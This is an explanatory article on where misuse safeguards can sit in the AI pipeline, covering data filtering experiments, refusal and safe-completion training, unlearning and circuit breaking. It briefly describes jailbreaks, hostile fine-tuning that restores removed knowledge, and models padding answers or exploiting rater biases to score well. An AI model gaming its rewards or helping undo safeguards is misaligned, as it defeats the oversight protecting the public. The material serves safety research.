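# Where in the AI Pipeline to Intervene Against Harmful Outputs

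## The path from training data to harm

AI models that generate text, images, computer code or biological designs can help people do harm. Someone may use one to make a sexual image of a neighbour, write a fraudulent email, break into a company's network or search for a new toxin. Several parties can help prevent such harm at different points between training and injury: the people who choose the training data, the developer who trains the model, the company that runs it as a service, the suppliers and platforms a misuser needs afterwards, and the police. Researchers and companies disagree about which of them should bear most of the responsibility. An early intervention can stop many harms at once, but it restricts doctors, students and security engineers as well as criminals. A late one can take account of what a particular person is doing, if anyone is still able to act.

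### From data to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides the making of a general-purpose model into six stages: data collection and curation, pretraining, post-training, integration into a working product, release, and monitoring after release. This section follows Claude Fable 5.1, which the American company Anthropic released in September 2026, through these stages.

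Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for one of its models describes training data that mixed public material from the internet, some of it gathered by the company's own web crawler, with public and private datasets and text generated by other models. Anthropic removed duplicates and ran classifiers, which are models that sort content into classes such as harmful and harmless, over the material. A data curator can try to prevent misuse at this stage through data filtering, which means removing selected material so that the model never learns it.

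Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. A neural network processes billions or trillions of examples, and whenever it makes a mistake, the training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it, which are called weights. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it, so much of the argument over safeguards depends on who has them. Bengio and colleagues say pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. That need for hardware gives chip makers, cloud companies and the governments that regulate them some say over who can train a large model.

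A freshly pretrained model has broad abilities but no training in when to refuse, which post-training supplies. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller set of data. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, a GPT-4-era overview for policymakers, describes two common sources of this data: worked examples of how to answer an irresponsible request, and scores that people or other AI models give to the model's answers. Developers can also attempt unlearning, which is post-training meant to remove knowledge the model already has. Anthropic post-trained Fable 5.1 to behave in line with a document it calls Claude's constitution.

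At the next stage, Anthropic made two products from one set of weights. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company kept this arrangement for the next version in November. A service operator can thus decide how much of a model's ability each customer can use.

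The operator can also decide what happens when a safeguard flags a request. In the June 2026 version of Fable 5, a weaker model answered questions on some sensitive topics. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, and acknowledged that some of the requests would be false positives, meaning harmless requests that a safeguard wrongly flags or blocks.

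Fable and Mythos are closed models, which users can reach only through services that the developer controls. The developer can therefore monitor use, ban accounts, and repair safeguards after release. Governments can also put pressure on the developer. In the summer of 2026, a jailbreak of Fable 5 (a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards) led the United States to impose export controls. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Anthropic brought the model back with a new classifier against the technique.

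None of this works for an open-weight model. Anyone can download the weights, nobody can recall them afterward, and a user who runs the model on private hardware has no operator watching. The Chinese lab Moonshot faced this problem in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and had to reduce the risk before release or leave the rest of society to deal with it. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the lab had removed cyberattack material from training before the open release.

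### From the output to the victim

The path to harm continues after the model answers. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides it into five steps: development of a capability, its diffusion to users, use, initial harm and wider impact. The paper's running example is spear phishing, the sending of deceptive messages tailored to a particular victim. A criminal uses a model to write emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer (use). One of the emails deceives an employee, and the criminal gets into the company's files (initial harm). The criminal then sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses (impact).

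Other people can intervene between each of these events. The company can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find. It can train employees, install software that warns of suspicious email and require a second person's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files. Even after a theft, false documents mixed in with the real ones make the stolen files less valuable. Police and courts act last, but Bernardi and colleagues say law enforcement has its main effect much earlier, because the prospect of punishment discourages people from trying.

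### The Misuse Chain

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives a general account of where to interrupt such a path. It covers only intentional misuse, not accidents, and describes a "Misuse Chain" with three links. A misuser first needs capabilities, so society can change which capabilities exist and who has them. The misuse then does harm by some route, and a platform or a mail provider can mitigate the harm by closing or narrowing that route. Afterwards, society can respond by punishing the culprit, compensating the victim or changing the rules. In 2019, for example, a Harvard student used an early language model to submit 1,001 comments to a public consultation in Idaho. Partly as a result, the US government's portal for public comments now requires visitors to pass a test meant to keep out bots.

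In this scheme, "capabilities" include resources other than AI, such as a poisoner's ingredients or a propagandist's authentic-looking accounts. A chemical supplier who refuses an order therefore limits capabilities, just as a curator does by deleting a document from the training data. Bernardi and colleagues instead separate measures that change the AI or its spread from everything society does further on, which includes withholding other resources. Their division is more useful for deciding who should act, because it falls where the developer's control ends.

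Developers can intervene at the capability stage without blocking anything. They can put an invisible watermark in a model's images, or keep a log that police can consult with a warrant. These measures barely affect ordinary users and make interventions at later stages more effective.

Blocking is another matter, since nearly every attempt to stop bad uses also hinders good ones. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and express it as the product of two ratios:

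Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

(Their prose at one point defines the Targetedness Ratio as use over misuse, the inverse of the equation, but the equation is the version that fits their argument.) When the product exceeds 1, the harm the intervention prevents outweighs the value it destroys, not counting the expense of running it.

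A made-up case shows how demanding this is. Suppose one request in 10,000 is a misuse, and a filter completely stops 90% of misuses and 1% of legitimate requests. Its Targetedness Ratio is a high 90, but there are 9,999 legitimate requests for every misuse. The filter therefore does more good than harm only if the average misuse does more than about 111 times as much harm as the average legitimate use does good. Help with a pathogen easily exceeds that threshold, but a tasteless picture may not.

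Few real numbers are available. Anderljung and Hazell give none for the full product and leave empirical estimates to others. When the harm is a rare catastrophe, any estimate of the average is close to a guess. Side effects are also hard to quantify. Academics who lose access to a leading model can no longer examine it for faults. Other side effects are beneficial. The paper cites an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would receive 300 times as much spam if firms had not invested in stopping it, in which case far fewer people would use email.

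### When to restrict capabilities

Other things being equal, Anderljung and Hazell expect later interventions to be better targeted, because more facts are known by then. A question about how to attack a network may come from a criminal or from the engineer who protects it, and the developer of a language model often cannot tell which. Police work mostly follows this logic and deals with crimes after people commit them. One exception to this approach is the treaty controls on the ingredients of chemical weapons.

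The paper gives three conditions, any of which strengthens the case for restricting a capability. The first is that measures at the other stages are not effective enough, as with nuclear weapons, against which defence is hard and retaliation is dangerous. The second is that the harm from misuse is large, either in absolute terms or relative to the benefits. An application built to undress people in photographs, for example, has so little legitimate use that its loss would not matter. The third is that the restriction barely affects legitimate use, as with the watermark.

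These conditions favour different stages in different cases. In 2021 two researchers set a drug-discovery model to search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, and within hours it had listed more than 40,000. Defence against a chemical attack is difficult and punishment comes too late, so Anderljung and Hazell favour restricting capabilities. They recommend providing access to such models only through a service that filters and logs their output and, probably more important, screening by the companies that synthesise chemicals to order. For harmful images, they thought the prompt filters of 2023 were too crude and likely to produce many more false positives than correct catches. They had more hope for watermarks that help platforms recognise generated images and then label or remove them. Spear-phishing emails read much like marketing emails, so restricting the model is a poor way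 to stop them. The best defence may be software in the recipient's inbox that flags suspicious messages, whether or not a machine wrote them.

Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) had already made a similar map for propaganda alone in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*. A propagandist needs a capable model, access to it, a way to distribute messages and an audience that will believe them, so they sorted the remedies into four matching stages: model design, model access, content dissemination and belief formation. Their examples include using training data that makes a model's output detectable and running media literacy campaigns. They found no "silver bullet". Work at the last two stages falls largely to platforms and schools, but a platform will struggle to know that a campaign used a language model unless the developer helps identify the text.

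### Three kinds of harm

How much the later stages can contribute depends on what still has to happen before the model's output causes harm. A sexual image of a real person is harmful as soon as the model produces it. A platform can limit how many people see the image and a court can punish its maker, but only after that harm has occurred.

Fraud and propaganda cause harm only once they reach a victim or an audience. A mail provider, bank or social network is usually between the sender and the target and sees the message, payment or account. The same output can also change category, as when somebody uses a sexual image for blackmail and it becomes a tool for fraud.

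Help with a pathogen or a cyberattack takes more steps to cause harm, because the misuser must turn the output into a physical or digital attack. That can require materials, equipment and practical skill, and obtaining some of these involves a chokepoint, a step outside the model that most misusers must take and that few organisations control. Buying synthetic DNA is the standard example, and Bengio and colleagues list screening DNA orders among the measures that make society more resilient. Hacking fits this pattern less well, because it requires no supplier who could refuse an order, and everyone who runs software has to defend it. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well measures outside the model work against harms that involve AI.

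### Three measures and five positions

Three measures make the stages comparable. Burden is the resources needed to build and run a safeguard, plus the legitimate work it blocks. Ease of evasion depends on the skill, money and time a determined person needs to get around the safeguard. Coverage is the range of harms that a safeguard at that stage can stop. The Misuse-Use Tradeoff deals mainly with burden and includes evasion only implicitly, through the share of misuses that a filter catches. That share will fall as people learn how the filter works, which is why Anderljung and Hazell advise against publishing the details of detection methods.

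Hardly anyone argues for intervening at only one stage. People disagree about where the main effort should go, and there are five broad answers.

- Remove dangerous material before training, as Moonshot did; the approach has an obvious appeal for any developer that gives its weights away.
- Train the model to refuse or to forget; fine-tuning was the primary method at OpenAI and Anthropic when Clifford wrote, and researchers on unlearning hope to remove the knowledge as well.
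- Screen requests and answers while people use the model, as Anthropic and other operators of closed models do.
- Guard the steps after the output, which Bernardi and colleagues urge as a complement to the rest, because the falling cost of training will put capable models in the hands of ever more developers, some of whom will leave the safeguards out.
- Combine safeguards from several stages, the practice that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes among its members and that the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence in depth.

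## The case for removing dangerous material before training

People who favour data filtering argue that a model cannot output information it never learned. Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests, but the knowledge stays in the weights, and a jailbreak or further fine-tuning can bring it out. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, describe the result as a "perpetual cat-and-mouse game". If the model lacks the knowledge, developers don't have to rely on a filter to catch every harmful request at the point of use.

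Removing dangerous material before training matters most for open-weight models. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, argues that suppressing knowledge after training could only work where people use the model through a service its developer monitors.

Supporters think filtering is useful for closed models too. Screening will let some jailbreaks through, and a developer can argue more convincingly that a model is safe if it still lacks dangerous knowledge even when people try to retrain it. Rathi and Radford add that a capable model with gaps in its knowledge would have to work out a dangerous answer at length in its written reasoning, which gives a monitoring system more to detect.

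### The Deep Ignorance experiment

The most thorough public test is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the paper that the blog post accompanies. *Deep Ignorance* compared models trained from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. It measured knowledge related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself, using WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions written by experts.

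Their filter began with a keyword blocklist. They had a language model extract specialised terms from 15,231 research papers on the topics the test covers, then check each term for relevance. They dropped terms that appeared too often in general biology papers, which left 6,178 terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, stayed in the training data. This step took little more computation than a text search.

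The rest could go on to a classifier, a small language model the team had fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents. The classifier took context into account, so a page telling people to cover their coughs could stay even though it mentioned pathogens.

The "strong" filter discarded every document that the blocklist flagged, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final phase on more specialised text. The "weak" filter was the same in the main part but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96%. In a test that included ordinary web pages, the blocklist alone caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant.

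Building both stages of the filter and running them over all the data took 0.83% as much computation as training one model.

Every model, filtered or unfiltered, had 6.9 billion parameters (weights) and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments). The filtered models' lower scores therefore cannot be due to a shorter training run.

Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the WMDP-Bio test, where random guessing scores 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a harder version of the test, in which the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others.

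| Training data | Threat-related questions, options shown | Threat-related questions, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | |

When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. When the options were shown, they scored noticeably better than guessing, though part of that margin may be skill at taking tests. Filtering barely changed the general scores. The unfiltered model had only modest ability itself, because the team stopped there to save money for more training runs, so the experiment shows that filtering can remove most of a small amount of knowledge.

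On ordinary questions, filtering was no better overall than circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden topic comes up. Circuit breaking did slightly better when the answer options were shown and slightly worse when they were hidden.

The methods performed differently when the team fine-tuned the models. It trained each one on research papers about the filtered topics for 10,000 steps (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights), covering about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted throughout. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps, and O'Brien and colleagues reported that filtering was more than ten times as resistant as their post-training baselines. Circuit breaking also wore off quickly when they fine-tuned on harmless Wikipedia text, as a company might when adapting a model to its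 own documents, while the filtered models' scores on the threat-related questions did not change.

O'Brien and colleagues did not claim that this much resistance is enough. The hostile fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, and anyone who can manage a hundred steps can probably manage thousands more. The team had more hope that good training material would be hard to collect, which other researchers dispute. The team also tried to strengthen the filter by adding documents full of plausible falsehoods about the topic, but this gave no clear benefit, and the models' scores rose on many of the tests.

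Anthropic ran a similar experiment on material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and found a smaller effect. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering reduced performance on a test of harmful knowledge by 33%, with accuracy falling from 33.7% to 30.8%. The 33% is measured relative to guessing, which would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of an 8.7-point margin. The researchers found no significant loss on tests of harmless abilities.

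The classifier that scored best on artificial test documents was a large model given written instructions. But when the researchers added it as a second check on real training data, the model trained on the filtered data had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained with no filter. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. A developer may therefore not learn that a filter is poor until after paying for a training run.

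### Filtering words instead of documents

A long, otherwise harmless article can contain one dangerous paragraph. A filter that works on whole documents must either discard the article or let the paragraph through. Rathi and Radford point to GPT-2, an early language model that picked up some French from short quotations in English pages. They tried filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents.

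The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, a closely related field. They first labelled a sample of text with a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable features, such as "references to health and medical information". They used these labels to train a small classifier that reads the words on both sides of each token, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. They then tried leaving the medical tokens in the text without training the model to predict them and, separately, replacing them with a blank marker.

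For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens did less damage to biology than filtering documents. The effect also grew with size. Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the effect as a "compute slowdown":

Slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest model, replacing the medical tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000, against about 30 for document filtering. A slowdown of 7,000 means that the model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. It doesn't measure the computation needed to restore the knowledge, which is far smaller. The figure is also an estimate from a curve fitted to models whose training compute varied by a factor of about 100, so a value in the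 thousands appears to lie beyond the range tested. The large gap between the two methods is more certain than the exact number.

Other tests support the same conclusion. The largest token-filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions but did only slightly worse in biology. Their free-form answers were often nonsense, such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Rathi and Radford needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens to restore medical prediction to the unfiltered level after token removal as after RMU, a leading unlearning method. After document filtering, they needed only 1.5 times as many as after RMU.

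Filtering could make refusal harder to teach, because a model may need to know a subject to recognise it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. Models trained without medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more. But the model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

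Their explanation is that a token-filtered model only has to distinguish familiar material from unfamiliar material. The same models were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse all questions about the removed subject, but would struggle to make it refuse one part of the subject and discuss another.

The weak point of filtering is labelling. When Rathi and Radford added random errors to their labels, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively and training a larger model, but this somewhat weakens the model's other abilities. Labelling also gets harder as models improve. In these experiments, the labelling systems were far more capable than the models being trained, an advantage frontier developers do not have. Rathi and Radford also warn that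 a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that filtering misses, and then the trend with model size could reverse.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Some researchers respond to the labelling problem by leaving the dangerous text in and controlling where the model stores what it learns. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve a small share of the parameters for the unwanted subject. Training then treats each piece of text according to its label:

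- Text with a dangerous label changes only the reserved parameters.
- Text with a safe label passes through the model with the reserved parameters switched off, so the rest learns to work without them.
- Text without a clear label trains the whole model in the usual way.

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, and most of the knowledge goes with them.

This method's advantage over filtering is that it can also remove much of what the model learns from text the labels miss. Once the reserved parameters begin to specialise, training on unlabelled text about the same subject mostly changes those parameters too. Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish children's stories. They left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens, all of which filtering would have left in the training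 data. After the removal, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on fewer than one million Spanish tokens.

They also removed knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring it took 350 steps of fine-tuning, the same as after a strict filter that also discarded medicine, chemistry and environmental science, compared with 50 steps after RMU. The method slowed general learning by about 5%. The models were very small, with 64 million and 254 million parameters, and the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text.

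Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. They gave a model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. A developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run yields 16 versions of the model. A vetted virology laboratory could use one version and the public another. With filtering, a developer would have to train a separate model for each version.

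With accurate labels, removing a module worked about as well as filtering. When Roland and colleagues left half of the training data unlabelled, the filtered model ended up about as good at the supposedly removed subjects as an unfiltered model 85% of the way through training. The modular model was about as good as one 60% of the way through, which is better but still leaves a good deal of ability by that measure. The team also tested models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that filtering removed more as models grew, which supports Rathi and Radford's result, though it trained the largest models only once each.

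No developer is known to use the method in a product. Anthropic took part in the research, but its post *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that the company has not applied the method to any Claude model and may never do so. The post calls ordinary filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces a single fixed set of abilities. It also says that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method, including modules and filtering, can separate them.

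Other proposals use the dangerous text differently. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) puts a special tag in front of hazardous sentences, so that the model keeps the knowledge but learns which answers to refuse. The argument for this is that hazardous and useful science share vocabulary and concepts. Chen and colleagues object to tagging in general because the model still acquires the knowledge, and a jailbreak may draw it out. *DETER* (2026) explores using the excluded text to suppress the subject repeatedly during pretraining, in the hope of making the finished model harder to fine-tune on it.

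### What developers disclose

Filtering is already common, but outsiders can rarely judge how well companies do it. O'Brien and colleagues found that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all publicly mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what it removed, how much, by what method, or how it checked the result. OpenAI, for instance, wrote that it had filtered harmful content from the data for its 2025 open-weight model, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge".

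Deep Ignorance co-author Stella Biderman told Fortune (2025) that companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining, for competitive reasons and because they worry about copyright claims. Safety can also justify some secrecy. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the documents they had filtered out, since these would show people which material is dangerous.

More recent disclosures vary in detail. Moonshot named cyberattack material, while the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data, and leaves filters for individual harms to future training. Developers of biological models have been more specific. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which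 include humans, other animals and plants. Developers who say they filter their data can therefore mean anything from removing pornography to a targeted attempt to keep knowledge of dangerous biology out of a model.

### Information supplied in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information if it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models answered well when given the summary, because filtering had preserved their general ability to understand text, as the developers wanted. A model that can search the web could find dangerous texts itself. Circuit breaking reduced the models' ability to use information in the prompt, which is one reason the team recommends combining safeguards.

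O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model adds little if the information is easy to find, because a person could search for it directly. This argument is persuasive for a single fact, but weaker when the hard part is understanding a technical paper or connecting several of them, because a capable model can help with that.

In a closed model, the same property can be useful. A provider could keep sensitive knowledge out of the weights, store it in a separate database, and give only trusted users access.

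O'Brien, the paper's lead author, has since written in an online post that filtering alone is "insufficient for open-weight safety", and that he worries companies are treating it as a robust solution. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models become more capable. He thinks open-weight developers need a way to stop a model from reasoning about the dangerous subject at all, and that this depends more on new science than on scaling up known techniques.

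### Knowledge and propensity

Filtering has a much worse record against toxic language. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reported that removing toxic text made a model less likely to produce such text but also worse at recognising it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found that models trained on more toxic text produced more of it at first but were easier to correct in post-training. This benefit may reverse if the share of toxic text in the training data grows too large.

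Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *Safety Pretraining*. They rewrote harmful web pages to keep the facts but present them in a better context, rather than relying on deletion. For example, they turned the caption of a postcard showing a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. They also added examples of refusals and tagged harmful passages. Together, these measures cut the success rate of attacks on their model from 38.8% to 8.4%.

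Filtering alone did less well. O'Brien and colleagues report that Maini's team and *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* both found that filtered models were sometimes less robust to certain prompts than unfiltered ones, even after safety training. O'Brien's team also tested two of Maini's 1.7-billion-parameter models. The filtered one resisted hostile fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered one and was considerably more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers.

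O'Brien and colleagues propose a distinction between knowledge and propensities to reconcile this with their own results. A model can learn a precise laboratory method only from the few documents that contain it. If those documents are missing, the model cannot easily reconstruct the method from its other training data. A propensity, such as being abusive or going along with a harmful request, requires no special facts. The model can assemble an insult from ordinary words, and some exposure to abuse may help it learn what to avoid.

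O'Brien and colleagues present this as a hypothesis. The evidence comes from comparing separate projects whose models differed in size and training data, and none of the projects filtered the same model for both kinds of material. Other findings are consistent with the hypothesis. Rathi and Radford's models could learn to refuse medical questions because medical language was unfamiliar to them, whereas the words in a toxic sentence are familiar from harmless ones. Bengio and colleagues also conclude that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

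If the distinction holds, filtering would be promising against misuse that depends on specialised facts, as in parts of biology and chemistry. It would do little about harassment, propaganda or fraudulent emails, which mostly require fluent writing. Hacking is harder to classify because particular attack techniques are specialised knowledge, but much of the work is ordinary programming, which no developer of a coding model would filter out.

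### A decision made in advance

A developer must choose what to filter before the most expensive stage of training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments with pretraining data as potentially expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback. Even the relatively small models in the Deep Ignorance project required a computing contract worth $476,000. A company building frontier models cannot try a dozen filters on full-sized models and keep the best.

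A filter that removed too much is easier to correct. Rathi and Radford found that filtering has most of its effect early in training, so a developer could restore the missing subject later for trusted users without starting again. They expect that restoring it would still be expensive for an attacker. Removable modules also let the developer choose after training which ones to delete, but someone must have named the subject and labelled enough examples before training.

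Removing material from training data can also serve political ends. *Position* (2026), a paper on how safety methods can serve censors, warns that a government could filter or manipulate public datasets and so influence the models of developers who unknowingly use them. The paper also considers pretraining the hardest stage to misuse this way, because changing the data means training again from scratch, which only well-resourced organisations can afford. A well-meaning developer that discovers a dangerous ability only after the model is finished must likewise either pay to repeat the pretraining or try to change the existing model.

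## The case for training the model to refuse or forget

A developer who discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model can respond with post-training instead of repeating pretraining. Post-training starts from the existing weights and needs far less data, and the developer can repeat it whenever testers find a new problem. Because it changes the weights, its effects carry over to every product built on the model, including products from companies that add no safeguards of their own.

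Supporters also value a trained model's ability to judge context. A data filter removes a subject for everyone, whereas a trained model can explain to a nurse how an overdose damages the liver and refuse the same explanation to someone who has just threatened a relative. It can also apply different limits to different groups of users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a model trained to be stricter with users under 18 and to refuse a wider range of requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk.

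However, the model usually cannot verify the context it is given. Anthropic found that its model Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than the earlier Claude Opus 5.

### Examples, ratings and written rules

Developers usually begin refusal training by pairing harmful requests with good answers, such as polite refusals, and fine-tuning the model to imitate those answers. Because no set of examples covers every request, they then use reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a person or another model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers increasingly get these scores from AI models that apply written principles, since human ratings are harder to collect in bulk. With either kind of rater, the model learns to do whatever scores well, which can include padding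 its answers or appealing to the raters' biases.

OpenAI's version of training on written rules, which it used for its o1 and o3 models, is called deliberative alignment. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The developers give a reasoning model a request along with the company's policy on such requests, and tell it to consult the policy before answering. They record its reasoning and answer, and a second model discards the unsafe cases. They then fine-tune the model on the remaining cases without the policy text in the prompt, so it learns to recall the rules unaided. After that, they train it with reinforcement learning.

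None of these methods deletes what the model learned in pretraining. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a pretrained model already has internal patterns that represent harmful content, and that post-training routes those patterns to refusals. The paper locates the decisive part of this routing in the last few layers, the final stages of computation before the model chooses a word.

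### Partial answers in place of refusals

Older refusal training taught models to either answer a request fully or refuse it. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI illustrate the weakness of this approach with two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. The model o3 answered the prompt that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded more suspicious, although a full answer to either would have been equally dangerous.

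Their alternative, safe completion, bases the safety decision on the answer instead of the request. The model may answer in full, give general information without working instructions, or decline and suggest something safer. OpenAI rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour to match, and now asks whether an answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". The model can give a broad overview of well-known methods to someone who asks how car thieves operate, but it refuses to help someone who announces a plan to blow up a building, even if the information would otherwise be acceptable.

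The main change in training is to the reward. One model scores each answer for safety (*s*) and another for helpfulness (*h*), both from 0 to 1, and the two scores are multiplied:

Reward = *h* × *s*

In a made-up example, a complete and dangerous answer has *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal with *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1 earns 0.1, and a general explanation with *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1 earns 0.6, so training favours the explanation. The helpfulness score includes indirect help, such as giving a reason for the refusal, so the model can earn a reward even when it must decline. The model can still trade some safety for helpfulness, since a fuller answer with a minor violation (*h* = 1, *s* = 0.8) would earn 0.8.

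OpenAI trained two otherwise matching models, one with refusals and one with safe completions, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. An AI grader found the safe-completion model safer on dual-use requests, which look legitimate but could serve a harmful purpose. The two models were similarly safe on plainly malicious requests overall, though the safe-completion model did slightly worse on those about illicit acts. Human reviewers then compared the models on 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal model's more helpful 30% of the time. Most of the benefit in the controlled test was therefore in helpfulness.

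GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe completions, beat o3 by larger margins, but the two models differ in many other ways. GPT-5's unsafe answers were also less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the grader put 14.7% of them in the two most harmful categories, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Other researchers want to keep refusals but make them more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on answers that include explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method changes what the model says when it refuses, without changing which requests it refuses.

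### Unlearning

Unlearning began as a response to privacy law. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) explains that the early aim was a model indistinguishable from one retrained without a particular person's data. One technique divided the training data into portions, so that deleting a record meant retraining only part of the system. Even partial retraining takes too much computation for a model with billions of parameters, so language model researchers look for approximations.

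The survey *SoK* (2025) divides methods into those that aim to remove knowledge and those that aim to suppress it. Removal methods typically run training in reverse, adjusting the weights so that the model gets worse at predicting the unwanted text. Thorough removal often means changing every parameter, which can damage other abilities, and it is hard to guarantee that nothing remains. Suppression is easier because it only has to keep the information from appearing in the output. Suppression methods can act on the prompt, on the model's internal activity or on the scores it gives to possible next words.

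RMU, the unlearning method that Rathi and Radford compared with token filtering, changes a model's activations, the numbers that each layer produces and passes to the next. It trains the model so that text on the forbidden subject produces large activations in an arbitrary, fixed direction. These activations are of little use to later layers.

The Frontier Model Forum still classes unlearning as exploratory. Besides the risk that someone restores the knowledge, it points out that a model may infer a removed fact from related facts it still has.

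### Circuit breaking

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) extended the idea behind RMU from hazardous knowledge to harmful outputs in general. They reasoned that people can phrase a harmful request in many ways, but the model has to pass through similar internal states to write the harmful answer. If training disrupts those states, the developer does not have to anticipate each jailbreak.

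The method needs two collections of text. One contains harmful answers. The other contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, along with examples of refusals if the model already knows how to refuse. During training, the researchers compare the activations of the model they are changing with those of a frozen copy of the original, and minimise this quantity:

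Loss = *a* × max(0, similarity on harmful text) + *b* × distance on ordinary text

Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between the old and new activations, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term pushes the model's activations on harmful text away from their original direction until the old and new activations are at right angles. The second term penalises any change in activations on ordinary text. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and gradually shifts it until the two terms count equally. If the model later begins a harmful answer, its internal processing breaks down and it cannot finish.

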